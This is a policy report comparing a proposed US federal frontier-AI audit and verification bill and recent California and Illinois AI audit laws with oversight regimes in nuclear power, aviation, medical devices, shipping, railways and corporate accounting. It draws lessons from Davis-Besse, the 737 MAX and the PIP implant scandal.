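Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force while the case proceeds. An emergency power has to work quickly, and a judge might need weeks to understand the evidence. But the Secretary is a politician who can override the Under Secretary's advice, and whoever conducts the hearing works for the Secretary. A company that had fallen out with the administration could lose more than six weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence.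 The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, which would at least make such abuse hard to hide.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if both chambers haven't passed it by then.

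### What the states have done

Several states have moved faster. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

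Illinois filled this gap in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It follows the California and New York laws closely but is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of whether frontier developers comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

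California passed two laws about those who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to create a system for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider each organisation's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

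Unlike the federal bill, SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, so a firm that audits recruitment tools could apply to become a designated verifier. But no company has to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit done to the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Designation might therefore work mainly as a mark of quality, as the British government hopes its professional register will.

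An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the non-profit Fathom sponsored that version, several AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The final text that passed did not include the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate.

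The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, and the public can report misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit, or take on a client if they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. Under the final version, an auditor could join a client as soon as the audit ends.

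If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer them for prosecution. The register mainly records who auditors are, and registration doesn't prove that they are good at the work. The responsible agency estimated that running the register under a 2025 version of the bill could cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

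Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". In December, California lawmakers proposed a further step, the Assure Act. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the act would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Resident auditors could notice a rushed decision or a risky internal deployment in time to question it. But they would also work every day alongside the people they were checking, and might come to share those people's views.

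The table compares the two checks in the federal bill with California's SB 813.

| | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large and very large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Who qualifies to do it | A competent third party, without a licence | A firm licensed by the Under Secretary | An auditor designated by a state agency |
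| Who pays | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer hires the verifier; regulations would govern conflicts of interest | The assessed company may pay; the fee can't depend on the result |
| What access it gives | All information reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Unredacted information, staff and systems, subject to narrow confidentiality rules | No right of access |
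| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency; the auditor can't | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency; the verifier must refer imminent risks | Nobody under this law |

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that can choose its verifier may choose the most forgiving one. Notified bodies also have a reason to please their clients, but verifiers of frontier developers would have far fewer possible clients. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If there were five, a verifier that lost one as a client would lose a fifth of its market.

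In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield propose that the government set how well all private regulators must meet public goals, leaving them to compete on matters such as price and convenience. This works if the government can detect a regulator that falls below the required level. With catastrophic risks, it would have to do so before anything went wrong, by judging the quality of the regulator's methods and reasoning.

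The FRONTIER Act gives officials some means of doing this. They see each report at the same time as the developer, can ask for the evidence behind it, and can order another assessment to check the findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

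These measures would work well against a developer that tried to hide a bad report, but less well against a verifier that never wrote one. Because the standard weighs risks against benefits, a lenient verifier could accept the developer's optimistic forecast of the benefits instead of falsifying a test result. An official who wanted to revoke its licence would then have to show that the forecast was unreasonable. Officials would also need staff to read the evidence closely, and a shortage of such staff made private verifiers attractive in the first place.

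### Burden and secrecy

A very large developer would face an audit and at least two licensed assessments every year. It would also normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All of this takes time from engineers who understand the models, often the people the company can least spare. Some of the work would overlap, since the auditor and the verifier both examine how the company manages risk.

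The cost is easier to defend for these companies than for most, because a developer reaches the upper tier only after spending at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Franklin argues that the thresholds leave smaller firms free to build products. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence, which avoids the EU's problem of a fixed deadline with too few assessors. But if no verifier qualifies, the duty never begins.

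Outside access also creates more opportunities for theft. A spy who couldn't break into a developer might try its verifier or one of the verifier's subcontractors. The bill makes subcontractors follow the same confidentiality rules, requires a secure way of submitting reports, and exempts the material from freedom of information requests. For the annual audit, the developer can insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to spot a contradiction between two long documents.

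The rules for licensed verifiers allow only precautions that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They don't mention national security or cybersecurity, although the rules for auditors do. Verifiers have deeper access than auditors, so this may be a drafting mistake. If it isn't, a developer might have to let a verifier handle material that a foreign government would want to steal.

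### State laws under a federal standard

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The June draft of the wider package would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date.

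The sponsors, including Scott Peters, want to spare developers what he calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Fifty sets of auditors asking slightly different questions would waste a lot of effort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal that OpenAI made in June, under which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Illinois has applied the same reasoning to its cities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state.

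So far, though, the three state laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, and lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Illinois could add its audit requirement because California's law left other states free to legislate. Under a permanent federal standard, a gap discovered later would remain until Congress acted, and Congress has been much slower than the states.

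The bill leaves states some influence. Their attorneys general can request the reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. California's two laws about auditors might largely remain in force, because they regulate auditors rather than developers.

The Illinois audit would be more at risk. The word "new" leaves room to argue that laws already in force could stand, but a court might well disagree. The limits on the states also have no separate starting date, whereas the federal audits would begin a year after the bill became law, so developers could face neither state nor federal audits during that year. California would probably be unable to put auditors inside frontier companies, because the bill reserves that kind of outside verification to the federal government.

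## How nuclear power and aviation give public regulators the power to stop

The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a frontier model exists only in a bill, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators have been able to shut down reactors and ground aircraft for decades. Their record includes two cases in which American regulators hesitated to use that power to stop something dangerous.

### The British nuclear site licence

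Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence from ONR. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains how a company gets one. The company may still be recruiting when it applies, but ONR grants the licence only once it is satisfied that the company can manage nuclear safety on the site. The company may first have to spend a period acting as if it already held the licence, so ONR can see how well the company's procedures work. The company can hire contractors, but it needs enough expertise of its own to specify their work, supervise it and judge the result. If ONR refuses the licence, the company has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask for a review of the process or go to court.

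The licence comes with 36 standard conditions, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Most set a goal and leave the company to work out how to meet it. Under one condition, only "suitably qualified and experienced" people may do work that could affect safety. If ONR decides that someone with formal authority to supervise operations is unfit for the role, the company must remove them from it.

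The company also has to check itself. It must write a safety case (the documents that justify the plant's safety at each phase of its life) and have arrangements for assessing it. It must also set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of its operations. ONR can object to any member and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee can't stop anything, but if the company intends to reject its advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. The White House accord also relies on a committee, but gives no regulator the right to be told of such a disagreement.

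ONR typically places hold points before the company pours the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, before it brings fuel to the site, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. ONR can also direct the company to shut down any plant, operation or process by a deadline ONR sets. The company then needs ONR's consent to restart, so it has to show that restarting is safe. The condition doesn't require ONR to find an imminent danger first, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to do so.

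Another condition requires the company to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and lets ONR halt a reorganisation. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator step in when a developer disbanded its safety team, perhaps long before the developer had a dangerous model.

### ONR's staff, money and methods

ONR had an average of 658 staff in the year to March 2026 and spent £105.7 million, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its staff oversee about three dozen licensed sites, and their duties include security and the transport of radioactive material. Even allowing for administrators, ONR has far more staff per site than the EU AI Office has per developer. ONR's median pay is about £87,000, yet it still complains of a skills shortage across the industry.

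The nuclear industry provided £98.5 million of ONR's £105.5 million income that year. But a nuclear operator, unlike a notified body's client, can't switch to another assessor, so ONR loses no business when it refuses consent.

Pressure can come from the government instead. Ministers want to build more reactors and have asked ONR to remove unnecessary burdens. In July 2026 they announced that the energy department, which is responsible for the new reactor programme, would replace the Department for Work and Pensions as ONR's sponsor. The energy department doesn't take ONR's safety decisions, but it will oversee the governance of a regulator that can delay the department's projects.

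ONR can put pressure on an operator without shutting it down. It gives each site a level of regulatory attention, and in 2025/26 it moved Hartlepool power station to the highest level, "significantly enhanced", and returned Devonport dockyard to routine. Such alternatives matter at Sellafield, in north-west England, where the operator is trying to remove radioactive waste from old ponds and silos. A general shutdown would leave the waste where it is, so ONR has been pressing Sellafield to work faster.

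### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also order a plant to shut down. It recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. In the early 2020s it had about 2,800 staff and spent roughly $900 million a year. It stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they can watch the work every day, and sends specialists to join them for particular inspections. The NRC's *Inspection Report* (2025) on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio names a senior resident inspector and two visiting engineers.

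The best-known test of the NRC's power to stop a plant also took place at Davis-Besse. In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking plants to look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Plants that hadn't yet done so were to shut down and inspect by 31 December. By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not inspected, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). An official later said the bulletin was not a regulatory requirement.

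The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to run the plant until 31 March 2002. On 21 November, NRC staff circulated a draft order to shut it by the end of December. They never issued the order and instead accepted a shutdown on 16 February, about halfway between the two proposed dates.

When the plant did shut, workers found that boric acid from the cracked nozzles had eaten a hole through the steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the reactor's pressurised cooling water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

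According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, strongly disagreed. In the NRC's letter of reply (2003), he argued that the draft had never been the staff's final view. He said they had prepared it in case they needed it, and remained open to evidence that might justify running the plant into the new year. If so, the draft may have done some good, since FirstEnergy shut the plant about six weeks earlier than planned. In NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, anti-nuclear campaigners argue that the staff had first determined, after more deliberation, that the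 plant's safety violations created a potentially hazardous condition, and then backed down.

When the NRC agreed to the delay and let the plant keep running, nobody there knew about the hole, but they did know the company hadn't done the inspection that would have settled the matter. A hold point would have kept the plant shut until the company produced the evidence, whereas the NRC felt that to issue a shutdown order it had to prove the danger itself.

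*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the NRC also had no guidance specifically for deciding whether to shut a plant, so its staff had borrowed guidance written for licence changes. The staff had also underestimated the risk. An official defending an expensive order needs to be able to point to a rule the plant has broken or a level of risk it has exceeded.

The inspectors had missed the corrosion too, although some of them were based at the plant. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, according to *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Among other changes, the NRC gave inspectors more training in detecting corrosion and leaks, and changed its reviews of safety culture so that it would notice sooner when an operator stops putting safety first.

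Better training doesn't help if inspectors don't look in the right place. In July 2020 a leak shut California's Diablo Canyon plant for eight days. The NRC's Inspector General found that the agency hadn't inspected the area of the leak, though its reports recorded a "complete walkdown" (Bloomberg Law, *NRC Failed in Nuke Plant Inspection, Internal Watchdog Says*, 2022).

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

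The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks airliners at three stages. It approves the design with a type certificate, the manufacturer's system for building it with a production certificate, and each aircraft as safe to operate with an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can refuse any of these, and it can ground aircraft already in service.

The FAA has about 45,000 employees, but most run air traffic control. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it delegates many of the checks to manufacturers. The Organization Designation Authorization programme lets an approved company do certification work on the FAA's behalf, including issuing airworthiness certificates (AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*). The company's own employees do this work. They know the aircraft better than an outsider could,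 but the company pays them and can promote them. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, a few dozen FAA staff were supervising more than a thousand of these employees at Boeing.

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate. The aircraft was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). When a manufacturer updates an approved design, the FAA can concentrate on what has changed. This saves a lot of work on parts with a long safety record, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to describe a change as minor.

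### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

One of the changes was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot action. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). Both times a sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down.

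Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the aircraft's development. FAA engineers with a key role in certifying the aircraft later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. Boeing had also simulated MCAS activating by mistake. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, though pilots were usually assumed to respond within four, and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing hadn't given the FAA this result, and that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about it and didn't pass it on.

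The investigators, who worked for the committee's Democratic majority, listed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes. They also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on air travel, so it didn't depend on Boeing for income, but its dependence on Boeing for information was enough to undermine its oversight.

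The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA then kept it grounded in the United States for 20 months.

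By that December the FAA's analysts had a number that justified urgent action, so the delay wasn't due to ignorance of the risk. Grounding the planes would have been very expensive for Boeing and its airline customers. As at Davis-Besse, officials chose a plan that let operations continue while the company dealt with the problem.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the Act, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the company employees who will act on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates work on critical design features, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

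The reform kept delegation, since the FAA would otherwise have needed a huge number of new engineers, but tried to make sure the FAA itself dealt with the matters most likely to go wrong. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and warnings to the crew. The review took almost a decade. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October, after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026)).

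These checks on the design couldn't prevent a mistake in the factory. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Boeing workers hadn't refitted the bolts that hold it in place. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month.

A production limit is a useful halfway measure. It costs the manufacturer money every month until quality improves, but airlines still receive aircraft and the factory stays open. Officials may therefore be more willing to use it than a complete stop, and they can relax it gradually. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA raised Boeing's limit to 42 a month in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing now hopes to reach 52 in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). *Boeing clears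 key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing must complete an FAA audit of its new 737 assembly line before deliveries start.

The FAA has also restored delegation in steps. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner, in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to spend more time observing production. Over the next eight months, the FAA found that production quality was about the same whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all of them, and promised to continue its own inspections and audits.

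Taking turns was a sensible way to test a delegated assurer. A government could test licensed AI verifiers similarly, by repeating some of their assessments and comparing the findings. But the findings may match because both sides missed the same faults. The FAA was issuing all MAX airworthiness certificates itself when Alaska Airlines received the aircraft with the missing bolts, and that final check didn't reveal the fault. Inspectors who watch the work in the factory are more likely to notice a mistake before a panel hides it.

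The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that the goal was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the requirements. The FAA also worked closely with Boeing before the crashes. Boeing's plan to increase production to 52 aircraft a month should show whether the FAA is still willing to refuse an increase.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear and aviation regulators deal with few designs, which change slowly. Britain has nine operating reactors of only two types, according to the UK government, so an inspector can spend years getting to know one of them. Frontier developers may change a model or its safeguards within weeks. An AI regulator would have to keep learning about new systems, often from the companies that built them, which can be risky, as the FAA found with MCAS.

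Hold points are also easier to tolerate in long projects. A reactor takes years to build and may run for 60, so waiting a few months for consent adds relatively little. The same wait could use up much of a frontier model's commercial life. An AI regulator could shorten the wait by starting its assessment during training, as ONR does with reactors during construction, but it would need staff who could keep up with the developer.

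Nuclear and aviation regulators also have the advantage of relying on established physical science. Engineers know how acid corrodes steel and how much pressure a reactor lid must withstand. At Davis-Besse, the company could have settled the argument by shutting down the plant and inspecting it. No inspection can yet show as clearly that an AI model has no hidden aims, and experts don't agree on what result should count as a failure. The NRC struggled to justify a shutdown over cracked metal, and an AI regulator will find it harder to justify one over an ambiguous test result.

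The 737 MAX is closer to AI in this respect. Engineers understood the physics of flight very well, but they misjudged what would happen when software did something pilots didn't expect. A simulator test had exposed the mistake, but the result never reached the people who could have acted on it. An AI regulator will depend even more on developers' tests, because it has less established science to check their conclusions against.

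## How medical devices, ships, railways and company accounts are checked by private bodies

Nuclear and aviation inspectors work for the state, although manufacturers do some of the checking for them. For medical devices, ships, railways and company accounts, private firms do most of the checking. Usually, the company that needs the check chooses and pays the firm, and a public authority supervises from a distance. These sectors differ in what happens when the private firm objects.

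### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. It needed a certificate from a notified body to sell them in the EU, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and approved implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel.

Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some of the implants with a much cheaper industrial gel. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP hid this by keeping its purchases of industrial gel out of its books and falsifying invoices so that it seemed to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. It used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only by having the implant removed.

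TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Doctors reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and the French regulator recalled them in March 2010. By then up to 400,000 women had received them, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). PIP went bankrupt, and a court sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for four years.

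The law at the time let notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland arrive without warning, run tests and demand any information they needed to justify the certificate. But the European Commission found that notified bodies hardly ever made unannounced visits to the companies they checked, which were also their customers.

### What the courts said a notified body must do

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second reasoned that certification exists to let manufacturers sell their products, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough unless someone suspected a problem. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of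 Justice what the law required.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The judges allowed it some discretion because the law already required it to be independent and expert. But it had to stay alert and, once it had evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to decide whether the device could keep its certificate. The judges also held that a notified body's role is to protect patients. Whether a patient can claim damages from a careless one depends on national law.

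A notified body has to investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but it is unlikely to find any if it announces its visits and never checks the manufacturer's business records.

German and French courts reached opposite conclusions about the same eight visits. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. A French appeal court had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the judges thought this should have led to further investigation, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2024 the same court ruled in two more cases that the certifier could be liable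 because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that the fraud was "undetectable" (statement quoted in AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018), and the French criminal courts recognised the firm as one of PIP's victims. But a company can deceive an assessor who should have caught the fraud. Falsified invoices might well have fooled someone who read only PIP's own files, but TÜV Rheinland could also have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered.

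### Stricter rules and a long queue

After the scandal, the Commission and national governments started to inspect notified bodies jointly. Until then, each country had designated and supervised its own. By May 2014 the joint teams had assessed notified bodies in 22 countries, and every assessment found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the rules. In about half the countries, some of these were major. Common problems included poor evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data. Of the 22 notified bodies assessed in the first year, only five had made any unannounced visits. Another 14 had reserved the right to such visits in their contracts or certificates but had never made one.

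Since September 2013, a country has had to carry out a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other countries before designating a notified body for medical devices. One notified body lost its designation completely, and several others gave up the work before a joint team arrived. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make random unannounced visits, rotate their auditors, and check that a manufacturer has bought enough of a crucial raw material for the products it has made.

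A new law on medical devices followed in 2017 and took effect in May 2021. It required stronger clinical evidence, even for devices already on sale, and every notified body had to apply for designation again. The process took 842 days on average. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 25 in 2021. At least 42 had been active under the old rules in 2014.

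By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. Another 21,376 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, after which manufacturers could no longer have sold the devices they covered. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then. The European Commission warned of shortages that could put patients at risk, and legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. This kept thousands of devices on sale under the old certificates for years longer than planned.

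Capacity has since recovered. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) found 52 designated notified bodies in February 2026, which had issued about 18,000 certificates. Most of them still took 13 to 24 months from signing the contract to issue a certificate covering both the quality system and the product. But they seldom gave a lack of resources as a reason for refusing an application, and only 14 of the 52 said more than half of the applications they received were complete. In 2025 notified bodies cut their assessment staff by 8%, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The worst of the shortage therefore seems to have been temporary, though it lasted several years. Team-NB's members had just been through it when they warned of a shortage of notified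 bodies for AI.

Notified bodies rarely refuse applications outright. By February 2026 they had refused 989 out of about 32,000, most commonly because the device fell outside the notified body's designation or the application was incomplete. These figures don't measure how many unsafe devices the system stops, because a manufacturer may fix a faulty device or withdraw the application before it is refused.

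The European Commission concluded in December 2025 that the new rules were improving the safety and performance of devices, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. It also said that gaps in the clinical evidence made it difficult to show whether the law was meeting its safety objectives. It has proposed simpler rules, and wants experts from the Commission and other countries to take a larger part in monitoring notified bodies.

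### How a ship gets and loses its class

A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, began in London in 1760, when marine insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. A society approves a ship's plans, and its surveyors inspect the ship during construction. If the ship meets the rules, the society grants it "class". To stay in class, the ship needs a survey every year and a much more thorough one every five years. A surveyor who finds a defect can set a deadline for repairing it. If the owner misses the deadline or skips a survey, the society can suspend the ship's class and eventually withdraw it.

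A classification society can't detain a ship, but an owner whose ship loses its class will struggle to find any legal work for it. Insurers and charterers normally insist on class, and international safety rules require most large merchant ships to meet the structural standards of a recognised society. Many governments also authorise societies to issue official safety certificates for ships that fly their flag. However, the owner pays the society and can move the ship to another society.

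In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had taken over the ship's classification from the French society Bureau Veritas in 1998. A RINA surveyor had found corrosion the month before the sinking but allowed the ship to keep sailing, with closer checks to follow in January. French courts convicted RINA and the oil company Total of causing pollution. They rejected RINA's argument that it shared Malta's immunity because it had issued certificates on Malta's behalf. France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction in 2012.

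Other courts have been more lenient towards societies. When Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping over another tanker, the *Prestige*, which broke up in 2002, an American appeal court ruled against Spain because it hadn't shown that the society had acted recklessly.

The EU tightened its rules for classification societies in 2001 and again in 2009. Under Regulation 391/2009, a society that wants to certify ships for EU governments needs recognition from the Commission. It must have enough qualified staff and its own surveyors, and shipowners and shipbuilders must not control it. It also must not depend substantially on a single company for revenue. A licensed verifier with five frontier developers as its only possible clients would find this condition hard to meet. The Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years, helped by inspectors from the European Maritime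 Safety Agency. It can fine a society up to 5% of its relevant turnover or withdraw its recognition. Fines are useful because a withdrawal would disrupt every owner who relied on that society's certificates, including those with sound ships.

The 2009 rules also make it harder for a shipowner to escape a strict society by switching to another. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete survey history, including any overdue repairs. The new society can't issue its certificates until the owner has dealt with whatever is overdue.

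As a separate check, officials at European ports may inspect visiting ships and detain dangerous ones. The regional group of port authorities publishes figures on how often its members detain each society's ships for faults that the society should have caught. A society that competes by being lenient therefore risks a bad public record. Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer since the *Erika*, but single-hulled tankers like the *Erika* disappeared over the same period, so better supervision of the societies can't be the only cause.

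### The railway assessor's report

Railway assessment bodies get their role from the EU's common safety method for risk assessment (Regulation 402/2013), which applies when somebody wants to make a significant change to a railway, such as installing a new signalling system. They do not issue certificates, so they cannot withhold one. The company or organisation proposing the change, which the law calls the "proposer", judges for itself whether the change is significant, considering how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it could be monitored or reversed.

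If the change is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each is under control. It can do this by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar one already in safe use, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then checks whether the proposer has managed the risks properly and whether the results are sound.

To do this work, an assessment body needs accreditation or formal recognition by its country. It must meet the international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, and understand risk management, safety management and the part of the railway that is changing. The proposer usually appoints and pays the assessment body, which can belong to the same company if it is independent of the people responsible for the change. The body that accredited or recognised it monitors its work.

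The assessment body gives its report to the proposer, who decides what to do about the conclusions. The proposer must justify and document any disagreement with them, and then declare in writing that all identified hazards are under control. Some changes, such as a new type of train, also need authorisation from a public authority. The authority receives the report and the declaration, and can ask for further checks only if it can show a substantial safety risk. A favourable report therefore has a lot of influence, even though the assessment body can't approve or block anything.

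This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, because the proposer has to sign the declaration. It also creates a record that investigators can use after an accident. But a proposer can avoid the assessment by deciding that a change isn't significant. The regulation also doesn't require anybody to publish the report, so outsiders can't easily count how often proposers overrule their assessors.

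### What an auditor's opinion does

A company's auditor examines whether its accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Auditors qualify through exams and supervised experience, and an American firm must also register with a regulator before it can audit a listed company. The company pays the auditor, but in the United States a committee of independent directors has to appoint the auditor, so that the managers who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them.

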